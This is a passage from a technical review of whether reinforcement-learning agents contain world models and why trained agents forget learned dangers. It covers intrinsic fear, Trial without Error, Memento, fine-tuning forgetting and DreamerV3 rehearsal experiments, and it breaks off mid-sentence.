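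The recovery procedure offers the agent two bets and uses only its first action. Suppose a death sends the agent back to the entrance and it continues with the same goal, which satisfies the assumption that it can get from any state to any other. The agent bets on how many times it will die in ten trips through the doorway, stepping left first to bet on at most k deaths or right first to bet on more than k. With k = 7, more than seven deaths has a probability of 0.68, so a perfect agent steps right. With k = 8, at most eight deaths has a probability of 0.62, so it steps left. The switch at k = 8 gives an estimate of (8 − ½)/10 = 0.75 for the chance of dying on each trip, fairly close to the true 0.8. Betting on more trips makes the estimate more precise, and repeating the procedure for every transition yields a model of the whole environment. The experimenter can stop the agent after its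 first step, so it doesn't have to make any of the trips.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At a goal depth of 50, the recovered model's average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But these agents had an explicit world model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from behavior, but only the proof covers agents built without one.

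An agent with only one-step goals, by contrast, needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired next state, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent chooses perfectly for every such goal, its choices don't narrow the possible values of any single transition probability. For instance, if every action had the same effect, any choice would be optimal, whatever that effect was.

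An observer learns little about an agent's world model from seeing it avoid one guard. Suppose dying scores −1, reaching the exit scores 1 and turning aside scores 0. Turning aside is then the best choice whenever the guard kills more than half the time. Even an observer who knows that the agent chooses perfectly can infer only that the probability of being killed is at least 0.5. An agent that had only stored a value of −0.6 for approaching the guard would also turn aside. The theorem requires many such choices, including some under goals that send the agent toward the guard.

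It also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, only that its policy encodes one. It is still stronger than the older good regulator theorem, which people often cite for the claim that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. As Richens and colleagues point out, under that theorem even a policy with one fixed response, such as always turning left, counts as a model. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the newer result to less general agents and to environments that the agent sees only in part, which better fits the case of a guard hidden behind a doorway.

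### When the environment changes

Richens and colleagues assume a fixed environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that face several versions of an environment and have to work out which one they are in. Suppose a hall has two identical doors, and the guard stands behind the left door in one version and the right door in the other. If the agent has to use one of the doors, no single choice is safe in both versions. An agent that does well in both must therefore have a different memory in each when it reaches the hall.

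Their theorem applies when

ε_opt < ½ ρ γ^T ε_gap

Here ε_opt is the most by which the agent's expected return can fall short of the best possible. ρ is the minimum probability that a good agent reaches the hall at the relevant time, T is the latest such time, and ε_gap is the loss from choosing the wrong door. With ρ = 1, γ^T = 0.9 and ε_gap = 1, ε_opt has to be below 0.45. If ε_opt is 0.09, someone who could read the agent's memory in the hall could tell two equally common versions apart at least 90% of the time.

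The agent does not need memory if one action is good enough in both versions. For example, an agent that bypasses the hall through a side passage need not remember where the guard is. Even when memory is necessary, it may hold only "left" or "right", which is far from a model of how the guard behaves. Yamin and colleagues prove that a decoder can recover the local transition probabilities from memory, but only if the memory is sufficient to predict the values of a rich set of one-step test goals. This assumption is close to the conclusion, because predicting all those values is nearly the same as predicting the next state.

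The theory was tested in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork and the up and down controls are swapped in one of two versions. Agents with memory reached the correct end in 75% to 88% of episodes, compared with 19% for an agent without memory. When agents first arrived at the fork, a simple classifier could not identify the version from their internal activity. After they had tried one arm and come back, it was right 97% to 100% of the time for agents with memory and 50% for the agent without. A wrong move in ForkWorld delays the agent by only a few steps. If the guard kills the agent at the first wrong door, the agent gets the evidence just as the episode ends, and a memory that is cleared at the reset can't carry it to the next attempt.

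### Why decoding the danger is not enough

The ForkWorld classifier is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activity. Detecting a danger with a probe does not show that the agent's policy responds to it. A picture of the doorway contains the guard, so the activity of a network that processes the picture may carry information about him whether or not the policy uses it. A probe could detect "guard present" with high accuracy in an agent that turns aside because of the green wallpaper.

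An experimenter has to change the information to find out whether the policy uses it. One way is to alter only the part of the activity that encodes the guard and see whether the agent now walks on. If the agent's choice stays the same, the policy does not use the information the probe found, at least at this doorway.

Vakalis found that even the apparent importance of a source of information can mislead. She trained models that could get the same quantity from a single image or from changes over time. Either source was sufficient on its own. When both were available, the model used the image, even when removing the other source would have raised the training loss more. Only interventions on the trained model revealed which source it used.

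Decoding the guard's position also differs from predicting what he will do. A network may encode his position accurately and still predict that he will walk away when he is about to fire. Richens and colleagues make a similar distinction between a representation of the current state, which probes usually recover, and a model of how the state changes. Researchers have tested the two separately in Dreamer-family agents, which learn from imagined rollouts.

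### Tests that need no new death

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats in mazes. *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (Tolman, 1948) discusses a 1929 experiment by Blodgett in which one group of rats found food at the end of every run, while two others found none for the first several days. These two groups seemed to learn little at first, but their errors dropped sharply once food appeared. They had evidently learned something about the maze before they had a reason to show it, which is called latent learning. An agent that walks past a doorway the same way every time may likewise know more than its behavior shows.

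In another experiment, Tolman closed the path that rats had learned to take to food and offered them many new ones. According to Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013), if the rats had learned only which movements led to food, they should have chosen the paths most like the old one. Instead they chose a path that pointed toward the food. This is good evidence against a simple habit, though a sense of direction could produce the same choice without a map of the maze. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that readers distort Tolman's paper when they interpret it through later cognitive psychology. Even if they do, the experiments are useful because each changes the situation so that different explanations predict different behavior.

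The same method works for the guard. The experimenter changes one thing, puts the agent back at the entrance, records which way it turns, and stops the episode before anyone shoots.

| Change | Agent with a stored value | Agent with a score-only model | Agent with a guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the guard to the first doorway, in plain view | Still avoids the second doorway if the low value belongs to the place | The same, if the predicted loss belongs to the place | Avoids the first doorway and can use the second |
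| Let the agent meet the guard in another room, firing blanks | Still turns aside | Still turns aside if it predicts a single score for the doorway | Can walk through on the next attempt |
| Close the usual side passage and leave a longer safe route open | Falls back on its next-best stored value, which may be wrong | Finds the safe route if its predictions there are accurate | Finds the safe route if it also knows the layout |
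| Raise the value of the exit behind the guard to 10 | Still turns aside | Still turns aside until it learns new scores | Recalculates and walks through |

The last row follows from the earlier numbers. An agent that predicts a 20% chance of reaching the exit and an 80% chance of dying can calculate that the trip is now worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. A model that predicts only the flat −0.6 can't update it this way, because it doesn't predict the exit and the death separately. This test requires an agent that can take a new reward or goal as input, and many game-playing agents can't.

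Passing one test is not always decisive. An agent that attaches a low value to the sight of the guard, rather than to the place, would pass the relocation test without predicting anything. Closing the side passage can expose a stored value, but it does little to distinguish the two kinds of model, since a good score-only model also supports planning. The test with blanks is more informative, although a network with shared weights might raise its value for the doorway because it looks like the other room. An experimenter can check for this with a similar-looking doorway that leads to a different danger, such as acid. If the agent now walks into the acid, it has only become less cautious in general.

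The experimenter also has to allow for how the agent uses its model. MuZero plans while it plays, so its weights can stay fixed during the test. Other agents use a model mainly to train their policy or values between real steps, and they need time for this training after the change. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) tested an early example, Dyna, on a navigation task. Its Dyna-Q version updates its values after each real step, then repeats the update on outcomes that its model predicts. With the learning rate of 0.5 used earlier, one real death and five imagined repetitions of it lower the value of stepping through from 0 to −0.98. If the experimenter froze those values straight after the agent had met the harmless guard, the agent would still turn aside, even though its model had already changed.

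An agent with a model can also fail because the model is out of date. In a standard maze for testing Dyna agents, a shortcut opens after the agent has learned a longer route. Its model still has a wall there, so planning doesn't lead it to try the shortcut. A variant called Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus for actions that the agent hasn't tried for a long time. When Weatherwax reran the maze with the shortcut opening at step 3,000, Dyna-Q+ earned more reward than the version without the bonus, whether the agents made 0, 5 or 50 planning updates per step. Similarly, if an experimenter removes the guard from behind the doorway, an agent that has learned to expect him will keep turning aside, because nothing it can see from the corridor has changed.

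## Experiments on whether trained agents go back to old dangers

Agents without a world model can learn to avoid a danger, and most then keep training for a long time. Since 2016, researchers have tested in several games whether the agents still avoid it after this further training. Often they don't, but it is harder to show that an agent has forgotten the danger than to count its deaths.

### The hill game

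*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) introduces a small game in which DQN keeps dying. In Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position s between 0 and 1. On each turn the player moves left or right by 0.01, and the game adds random noise of about the same size. The reward is s, so it grows as the player climbs, but a player who goes past either end of the hill falls off and the episode ends.

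An agent that starts in the middle and always moves right falls after about 50 turns, with roughly 37 points. If it instead hovered at 0.8 once it got there, it would reach the same total a few turns later and could keep collecting points. A good policy needs only one threshold, where the agent moves right when below it and left when above it.

DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill. But with more training, it ended up moving right wherever it was, and it kept dying periodically. Lipton and colleagues found something similar in Cart-Pole, where the agent earns a point for every step that it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. A perfect policy would never drop the pole, but DQN settled at a constant rate of failures.

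They attribute the deaths to forgetting, because an agent that survives stops adding deaths to its training data.

### A separate store for danger

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network called the fear model. For any state s, it estimates the probability F(s) that the agent will die within a fixed number of steps, the fear radius. When the agent dies, the states within that radius of the death go into a danger buffer, and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on batches drawn equally from the two buffers. Deaths are rare enough for the danger buffer to keep the states from all of them, so the share of dangerous states in training stays at half however long the agent survives.

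The agent subtracts the predicted danger from its ordinary Q-learning target, which the paper writes here without a discount rate:

target = r + max_{a'} Q(s', a') − λF(s')

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. If the step ends in death, the target is r − λ. If λ is 0.5 and the agent steps toward the guard's doorway, into a state where F is 0.4, the target for that step drops by 0.2, even though the agent is still alive. The fear model isn't a world model, because it can't predict what the guard will do or what the next screen will look like.

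Such a penalty might also keep an agent away from good routes. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this cost for rewards between 0 and 1. If the best policy for the original game enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, then

η(π*) − η(π̃) ≤ λε

Here η is the average reward per step in the original game, π* is the best policy for that game, and π̃ is the best policy with the penalty. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, π̃ earns at most 0.005 less per step than π*. The hill game used λ = 40, for which the same ε allows a loss of 0.4. Once ε exceeds 0.025, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the most any policy can lose per step. This may well be the case on the hill, where the highest rewards lie right next to the drop. The theorem compares ideal policies, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find a good policy or keep it.

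On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. The method also far outperformed DQN in Cart-Pole, but its results there depended on the fear radius. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed often. In the bad runs, the fear model warned of danger only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20.

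The results on three Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more points and died fewer times than plain DQN. In Seaquest, it scored more points but died at about the same rate. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, plain DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. The Freeway result is evidence of faster learning, not better retention, since the plain agent had not yet learned a skill it could forget.

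### Whether forgetting explains the deaths

Lipton and colleagues trained DQN on deaths more often than on other experience, and it did no better than before. This counts against the simplest version of their explanation, which is that the agents died only because deaths had become too rare in their training data. If that were true, the extra training on deaths should have helped.

Lipton and colleagues concluded that the agent seems to need a danger zone around each death. Replaying a death corrects only the fatal step, whereas an agent with intrinsic fear is penalized each time it touches the edge of the zone, and it survives to learn from the penalty. But the methods also differ in the size of the penalty. The fear factor is 40, while the largest reward on the hill is 1, and replaying ordinary deaths doesn't add a penalty of that size. The researchers say that large negative rewards don't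 solve the problem for typical DQNs, but their comparison on the hill doesn't separate the effect of the larger penalty from that of the zone.

Forgetting is also a slightly odd explanation for the collapse into always moving right. An agent that does this from the middle of the hill falls about every 50 turns, so deaths quickly return to its training data. Nearly half of all batches of 32 steps drawn from this new experience would contain at least one death. A shortage of deaths could start the collapse, but it doesn't explain well why the collapse lasts.

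Other instabilities in Q-learning could contribute. Its targets depend on the network's own estimates, so an error in one value can spread to others. Lipton and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners oscillated or diverged. Churn could also contribute, because a single update can change an agent's preferred action in states outside the training batch. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) argues that these changes are a significant source of exploration. An agent whose estimates are right on average might therefore walk into the guard because one update briefly reversed the order of its two best actions. Tang and Berseth add that changes in the values and changes in the policy can reinforce each other.

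Forgetting and churn can produce the same number of deaths, but they should look different over time. If the agent forgets, the value it assigns to the fatal action should rise gradually while it trains elsewhere, and stay high until it dies again. If churn is responsible, the preference for the fatal action should come and go, often correcting itself within a few updates.

### Switching off learning in Pong

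Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested directly whether continued learning causes an agent to return to a danger. They added an artificial hazard to Pong by making the area near the bottom of the screen off limits to the agent's paddle. A separate program blocked and penalized every attempt to enter it, and the researchers could count these attempts. The agent used A3C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly and has no replay buffer.

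The experiments varied whether the agent kept learning and how it chose its actions. A stochastic policy draws each action at random according to the network's probabilities, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one. A deterministic policy always takes the most probable action.

| Policy | Attempts per episode, learning on | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.012 | 0.003 |
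| Deterministic | 0.079 | 0 |

When Saunders and colleagues made the policy deterministic, the attempts rose from about one in 83 episodes to one in 13, so random choice can't have caused all of them. The attempts stopped only when the researchers also set the learning rate to zero, which keeps every weight fixed. The game and the blocking program stayed the same, so the deterministic agent's attempts must have come from changes to its weights. For the stochastic agent, continued learning accounts for about three-quarters of the attempts, since turning it off cut the rate from about one in 83 episodes to about one in 333.

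Saunders and colleagues also tracked the probability the network assigned to the catastrophic action. After the agent had mastered Pong, this probability still varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. At 0.3, the agent would soon try the action again and receive another penalty.

This experiment is better evidence for forgetting than the hill game, and because A3C doesn't use Q-learning, it shows that the problem isn't limited to Q-learning. The design isolates the effect of continued learning, but that includes churn as well as forgetting, since both need weight updates. Freezing an agent also preserves whatever policy it has at that moment, so if the researchers had frozen this one when the probability was near 0.3, they might have counted many attempts. The zero in the table shows that the network could represent a safe policy, and the other results show that training kept moving it away from one.

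### Interference within a single game

Lipton and Saunders each studied a few small cases. In 2020, Fedus and colleagues used their copied agents to show that interference between parts of a game is common across Atari games. They called the experiment Memento, after a film about a man who can't form new memories. Copies of an improved version of DQN beat the originals in 75% of games, and copies of DQN itself gained a median of 17%.

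Several controls support interference as the cause. In Montezuma's Revenge, the original agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond the point where it got stuck, so it had found a way forward before. A new agent with random weights also got past that point when it started there. Across all games, doubling the training time brought a median gain of only 3.3%, and a larger network brought at most 7.4%.

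Some of the copies' 25% gain probably came from concentrated practice, because each copy played only the later part of the game and started every episode from the same state. When Fedus and colleagues started the copies from a variety of states, the median gain fell to 11.9%. The copies also never replayed the opening, so their scores can't show whether the original agent had begun to die in places it once passed safely. The prediction errors in Breakout are more suggestive of this, because training on later parts of the game damaged predictions about earlier parts more than the reverse.

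Fedus and colleagues measured low interference in Pong, while Saunders and colleagues saw forgetting there. Both results could hold, because an agent could share knowledge well between the situations it keeps meeting and still forget what it knew about one it no longer meets. Fedus and colleagues compared stretches of ordinary play at different scores, which all look much alike. Saunders and colleagues added a hazard that the normal game doesn't have, in a part of the screen that a successful agent learns to avoid.

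### Skills for places the agent no longer reaches

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues tested this kind of loss more directly in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024). Fine-tuning means training an already capable network further, usually on a new task. They divided the new task into close states, which the agent visits from the start, and far states, which it reaches only after mastering the close ones. An agent may begin with good skills for the far states and lose those skills before reaching them.

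In Montezuma's Revenge, researchers first trained an agent only on Room 7 and later rooms, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from Room 1. Throughout fine-tuning, they placed the agent directly in Room 7 and measured how often it succeeded, for example by collecting an item or leaving through a new exit. Its success rate dropped considerably while it was learning the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 by itself, but never returned to its original level. Because success declined for a long time while the agent wasn't reaching Room 7 in training and recovered once it was, the results fit forgetting much better than churn.

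The researchers then added methods that protect old skills. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier behavior:

penalty = Σ_i F_i (θ*_i − θ_i)²

θ*_i is the old value of weight i, θ_i is its current value, and F_i measures how important the weight was. Behavioral cloning instead protects the agent's choices. It keeps a store B of old states and penalizes the new policy π_θ for departing from the old policy π* in them:

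penalty = E_{s∼B}[D_KL(π*(s) ‖ π_θ(s))]

D_KL measures how much the two sets of action probabilities differ. A third method, kickstarting, applies the same penalty to states from the agent's current play. In Montezuma's Revenge, both EWC and behavioral cloning kept success in Room 7 close to its original level.

The losses were larger in NetHack, a dungeon game with a new random layout each time. The agent started from a network trained to imitate a strong rule-based program. Wołczyk and colleagues report these averages over 1,000 games per run, except for the starting network, whose score comes from earlier work:

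| Agent | Score | Turns per game | Dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network, before fine-tuning | 5,218 | – | – |
| Trained from scratch | 776 | 6,696 | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuned | 647 | 7,756 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuned with EWC | 3,976 | 16,725 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuned with behavioral cloning | 7,610 | 22,895 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuned with kickstarting | 10,588 | 24,436 | 2.66 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the agent's score by 88% and left it slightly worse than an agent trained from scratch. With kickstarting, the agent doubled its original score, and its games lasted about three times as long as with ordinary fine-tuning. Forgetting may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also turned off a bonus for random actions in the runs with retention methods. They left it on for ordinary fine-tuning, where it may have helped to disrupt the agent's skills.

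In another NetHack test, Wołczyk and colleagues loaded saved games at Sokoban, a puzzle level that the agent rarely reaches. Kickstarting had the best overall score but did poorly at preserving performance there. It uses only the agent's current play, which at first contained no Sokoban levels, whereas behavioral cloning kept rehearsing the level from stored games. Likewise, an agent that takes a different route and no longer sees the guard's doorway can't preserve its knowledge of the guard by rehearsing only what it now encounters.

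Forgetting depends on the agent's route through a task as well as the amount of training. In a robot task with several stages, Wołczyk and colleagues found no forgetting when the familiar stages came first, because the robot practiced them from the outset. When just one new stage came before them, most of the benefit of the earlier training disappeared. On a scale where 0 means learning no faster than a new network and 1 means performing perfectly from the start, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.18 on one familiar stage, while fine-tuning with behavioral cloning scored 0.93. With four new stages in front, the scores were 0 and 0.97.

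An agent that walks up to the guard's doorway in every episode and turns aside is more like the robot that practices its familiar stages first. It still practices turning aside, although it no longer sees what happens to an agent that doesn't. An agent that never enters the corridor doesn't practice turning aside or see what happens to an agent that fails to.

Protecting old experience in a replay buffer also worked in the robot task. Reserving 10% of the buffer for 10,000 steps from the familiar stages clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning. Lipton and colleagues did not have this success when they replayed deaths more often, perhaps because their buffer emphasized the moments of failure, while the robot's held whole stretches of competent behavior. Wołczyk and colleagues caution that their methods can do harm if the old policy was poor, because the methods also protect its mistakes.

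### When the replay buffer turns over

A study from November 2026 shows how closely forgetting can follow the contents of the replay buffer. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to park a simulated car in four layouts, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. An episode could end in a successful park, a crash or a timeout. They compared PPO, a common method that trains only on fresh experience, with SAC, which had a replay buffer of one million steps. (They also tested an agent with a world model.)

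PPO's success in the first layout, perpendicular parking, collapsed soon after the switch to the second. SAC kept its skill until about step 1.25 million, then began to lose it while its buffer still held about 250,000 steps of perpendicular parking, a quarter of its contents. This is possibly because the buffer drops its oldest steps first, and these probably include most of the crashes from when the agent was still learning. The study didn't test this explanation.

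When Nolle and colleagues instead chose a layout at random for each episode, all the agents succeeded about as often as agents trained on one layout. So the networks could represent all four skills at once, and the order of training caused the loss. EWC helped PPO only a little. By the end of training, success in the earlier layouts had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points without EWC and 76 with its best settings.

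This supports Lipton and colleagues' claim that a replay buffer protects knowledge only while it holds the relevant experience. But the experimenters removed the old layout here, whereas deaths disappear from an agent's data when it successfully avoids a guard. The measure also counts crashes and timeouts together, so an agent that had forgotten how to park might still have remembered how to avoid a collision.

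Task similarity does not reliably predict whether a new task will erase an old lesson. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained table-based Q-learning agents on pairs of route-finding tasks and found no significant independent effect of similarity on forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues did find an effect when they made new robot stages by adding a constant to every observation in the familiar ones. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 erased the skill completely. Graham's experiment also shows that a table-based agent can lose an old lesson if a new task changes the same table entries.

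### Teaching the danger in advance

More recent work has returned to the idea of storing information about danger separately. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an agent about a danger before the danger killed it. The agent has to walk along a simulated sidewalk to a goal. Stepping into the street ends the episode but brings no penalty, so the agent gets little information from its deaths.

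The researchers recorded 38 short examples of walking toward the danger and 38 of moving elsewhere, each three actions long, and trained a memory network on them. While the agent plays, the network compares the agent's recent views with the examples. If they resemble the dangerous ones closely enough, the agent receives a negative reward. A low threshold makes the agent cautious, while with a high one it is punished only for close matches.

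Episodes were limited to 150 steps. A plain PPO agent lasted 115 steps on average. Adding the fear signal raised this to 129 with a low threshold and 135 with a middle one, but lowered it to 108 with a high one. With an earlier version of the method, which compared single pictures instead of short sequences, the agent lasted only 61 steps. That version penalized the agent slightly at every step, so ending the episode early became the better choice, as in the earlier example of an agent that loses points for staying alive.

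The agents that lived longer hardly ever reached the goal. None of the versions averaged more than 0.001 in reward from the game itself, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that had access to a good policy. The modest gain in survival is some evidence that an agent can learn caution from other examples, without first dying. It isn't evidence of retention, because Sanchez and colleagues didn't test whether an agent that had learned a danger still avoided it after training on something else.

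Two papers use related designs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) stores unsafe states in a "flashbulb memory" and adds a cost whenever the current state resembles one of them. This is meant to correct underestimation, not forgetting, so a separate store of dangers may help even an agent that has forgotten nothing. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps a driving agent's average fear below a limit. It also gives steps that end in disaster such a low value that short-term rewards can't make up for them.

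### What a death count leaves out

Lipton and colleagues suggest that their Seaquest agent may have been giving up lives to score points, and a death count alone can't distinguish this from forgetting the danger.

The count also doesn't show how much an agent has forgotten. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, Wołczyk and colleagues' robot had a success rate of zero on a stage it had once mastered, yet its policy still gave high probability to some of the correct actions. A few wrong choices were enough to make every attempt fail. An agent could likewise fail to avoid the guard every time because of a small change in its policy at one step of the corridor.

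Wołczyk and colleagues compared the network's internal activity before and during fine-tuning, and found that the later layers of the policy generally changed more than the early ones. They also erased the network's last layer before fine-tuning, which made its choices random at first. When trained with a retention method, this network still learned faster than a new one, so the remaining layers held something useful that its initial behavior didn't show.

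Their main retention methods protected the policy but not the value function, which guides training but doesn't choose actions. An agent trained this way could keep avoiding the guard even after its value function no longer reflected the danger. An agent can also walk into the guard because its policy has changed, while its value function still rates the doorway as bad. Its deaths would look the same as if neither reflected the danger.

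## Experiments that test the world model and the policy separately

When a Dreamer agent starts dying again, researchers can more easily find out which part of it has changed, because it learns its world model and policy as separate networks. They can freeze one, retrain the other, and test each on its own.

### How a Dreamer agent learns from a death

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that stores its experience in a replay buffer, trains its world model on sequences from the buffer, and trains its policy on rollouts that the world model generates. If the guard shoots the agent at the second doorway, the world model and the policy can each learn something different from the shooting.

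| Part | What it computes | What the death can teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | A compact code for the screen, and the screen again from the code | To represent the guard, if he is visible |
| Latent dynamics | The next code, from a running memory and the last action | That a step through the doorway leads to a guard with a raised gun |
| Reward head | The reward at this step | A loss, if the game penalizes death |
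| Continuation head | The probability that the episode goes on | A probability near 0 after the step |
| Critic (the value function) | The return to expect from a state | A low value for states from which the policy walks through |
| Actor (the policy) | The probability of each action | To turn aside |

The world model learns from the recorded death, but the actor learns only from imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from a stored situation, which the agent encodes. The actor chooses an action, the model predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues, and the process repeats for about 15 steps. According to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the previous version, the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn from these rollouts.

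The agent scores an imagined rollout by working backward from its last step:

R_t = r_t + γc_t[(1 − λ)v_t + λR_{t+1}]

Here r_t is the predicted reward, v_t is the critic's estimate, and λ sets the weight of that estimate relative to the rest of the rollout. The continuation head outputs c_t, which is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends. Suppose the agent values the future beyond the doorway at 0.8 and the step itself brings no reward. With DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, the return is about 0.8 if c_t is 1 and exactly 0 if c_t is 0. If death carries no penalty, the agent therefore loses only the reward it had expected, as in Q-learning. If the continuation head is wrong, a fatal step can look attractive even when the dynamics model correctly predicts that the guard will fire.

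So a death affects the actor only if the buffer holds it, the model trains on it, and imagined rollouts start near the doorway and go through. Every rollout starts from a stored situation, so an agent whose buffer no longer contains the corridor stops practicing there, even if its model could still predict the guard.

### Which part forgets

Nijjer tested where this route fails. He trained small versions of DreamerV3, with 17 million weights in the world model and 1.8 million in the actor, on four tasks from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, in a fixed order. The agent has to unlock a door in DoorKey, find the gap in a wall in SimpleCrossing, find the gap in a strip of lava in LavaGap, and get from one room to another in MultiRoom. Stepping into the lava ends the episode.

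The buffer kept everything. An agent moved on to the next task once it had scored at least 0.6 on every task so far in three evaluations in a row, or after 150,000 steps. Nijjer ran the sequence with three random seeds. At the end, all three agents failed only SimpleCrossing, with scores of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25. They still scored about 0.96 on DoorKey, 0.94 on LavaGap and 0.8 on MultiRoom.

These agents had lost the ability to get past a harmless wall but had not forgotten the lava, so the study's main result is about a navigation skill. It is relevant to hazards only if agents can lose the ability to avoid them in the same way.

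In a simpler experiment with two tasks and no replay, the score on the first task fell from 0.96 to 0, 0.27 and 0.12 after the agent learned the second. Freezing the actor once it had mastered the first task didn't help, and the scores were 0, 0 and 0.07. The world model had kept learning, and its codes no longer meant what they had meant during the actor's training. For example, an actor might have learned to turn aside at the pattern of activity that encoded the guard, but the model might now encode the guard as a different pattern. When Nijjer froze the world model instead, the agent couldn't learn the second task at all, because its model could only generate the first. Nijjer stopped that test after one seed.

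With the full buffer, the world model deteriorated much less. Nijjer measured the gap between the reward it predicted at successful steps and the reward it predicted at steps that earned nothing. At the end of the four tasks, the gap for SimpleCrossing was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times as large as just after the agents learned the task. The gap was nearly as large on episodes recorded by the failing policy, and the model predicted no false rewards when that policy failed. The continuation head also detected the ends of episodes, with scores between 0.95 and 1.0 at every checkpoint.

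For these tests, the model apparently received the recorded screens up to and including the step in question. Recognizing an ending on the screen is easier than predicting it several steps ahead, which an agent has to do to avoid a danger.

The critic's result is harder to interpret. Its average value for states from old tasks rose from 0.84 to 0.91, which Nijjer counts as retention. But a critic should estimate the reward the current policy will earn, and the current policy averaged 0.37 on SimpleCrossing. If the critic's values on that task were close to 0.91, they were far too high.

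### Relearning from a frozen model

If the world model still contained the information needed for SimpleCrossing, an actor trained inside it should be able to relearn the skill. Nijjer froze each agent's final world model and retrained only the actor, on imagined rollouts that started from stored SimpleCrossing episodes. The actor got no new experience of the real task and had to reach a score of 0.75 within 20,000 updates.

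Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning failed on all three seeds. One actor reached 0.84 and then fell to 0.38, and another never got above 0.57. The third dropped to 0, and its score on another task fell to 0.08.

Imitation succeeded on all three. The actor again generated rollouts inside the model, but this time it was trained to copy the best quarter of them, as graded by the model's reward predictions and the critic. The scores rose from 0.38 to 0.85, from 0.66 to 0.92 and from 0.66 to 0.85 after 2,000 to 7,500 updates. Two of the actors started this test at 0.66, above the pass mark of 0.6 and well above the scores that had counted as forgetting, so individual measurements were probably quite noisy.

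This test gives better evidence than the probes do that the model retained something useful, because the rollouts had to stay accurate enough over 15 steps for the policy to learn a skill that worked in the real task. But the rollouts started from stored episodes, so the model's weights were not the only memory involved. The test also shows that the usual training failed even though the model was good enough for the policy to learn the skill from it.

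Nijjer lists possible reasons for that failure but didn't test them. One is that the critic overestimates the value of states. If it values the last state of a rollout at 0.91, an actor that wanders for 15 steps gets a discounted score of about 0.87, nearly as much as if it had reached the goal. The actor then gains little by learning the way through the wall. Another is that reinforcement learning makes large, erratic updates that damage other skills through shared weights, which would fit the actor that lost a second task.

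Nijjer then used imitation throughout training. After every 2,000 steps on a new task, the agent made 50 imitation updates for each earlier task. All three agents now passed all four tasks and averaged 0.82 on SimpleCrossing. Agents that instead copied successful real episodes from the buffer also passed every task but averaged 0.68 on SimpleCrossing. Most of the improvement over plain replay therefore came from imitation, and imagining new rollouts added a smaller amount.

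### How rehearsal taught agents to walk into lava

The first version of this rehearsal made the agents worse at avoiding lava. The three agents' final LavaGap scores were 0.76, 0.66 and 0.73, compared with about 0.94 under plain replay. Their performance was also unstable, and after learning the task they passed it in only 27%, 19% and 42% of later evaluations.

The error was in how the procedure scored rollouts, not in the world model, whose continuation head had detected endings correctly from the earliest checkpoint. The procedure added the predicted rewards over 15 steps to the critic's value for the last state. But a LavaGap episode takes only about ten steps, and 99.7% of the imagined ones ended before the rollout did. The model kept generating steps after the agent had died or reached the goal. It had never trained on such states, so the critic's values for them were noise.

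As a result, the grading was hardly better than chance at picking out good rollouts. The agent walked into lava in between 10% and 38% of the rollouts that the actor copied. The agent's model could recognize death, but the training procedure did not use that part of the model.

An obvious fix is to multiply each reward and value by the probability that the episode is still going. Nijjer found that this reversed the ranking on longer tasks. Reaching the goal also ends an episode, so the weighting removed the reward for success, while a rollout that wandered kept the critic's optimistic estimate. When Nijjer used this version to reteach a lost skill, the score stayed at 0.

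The rule that worked first computes the probability that the rollout reaches step t at all:

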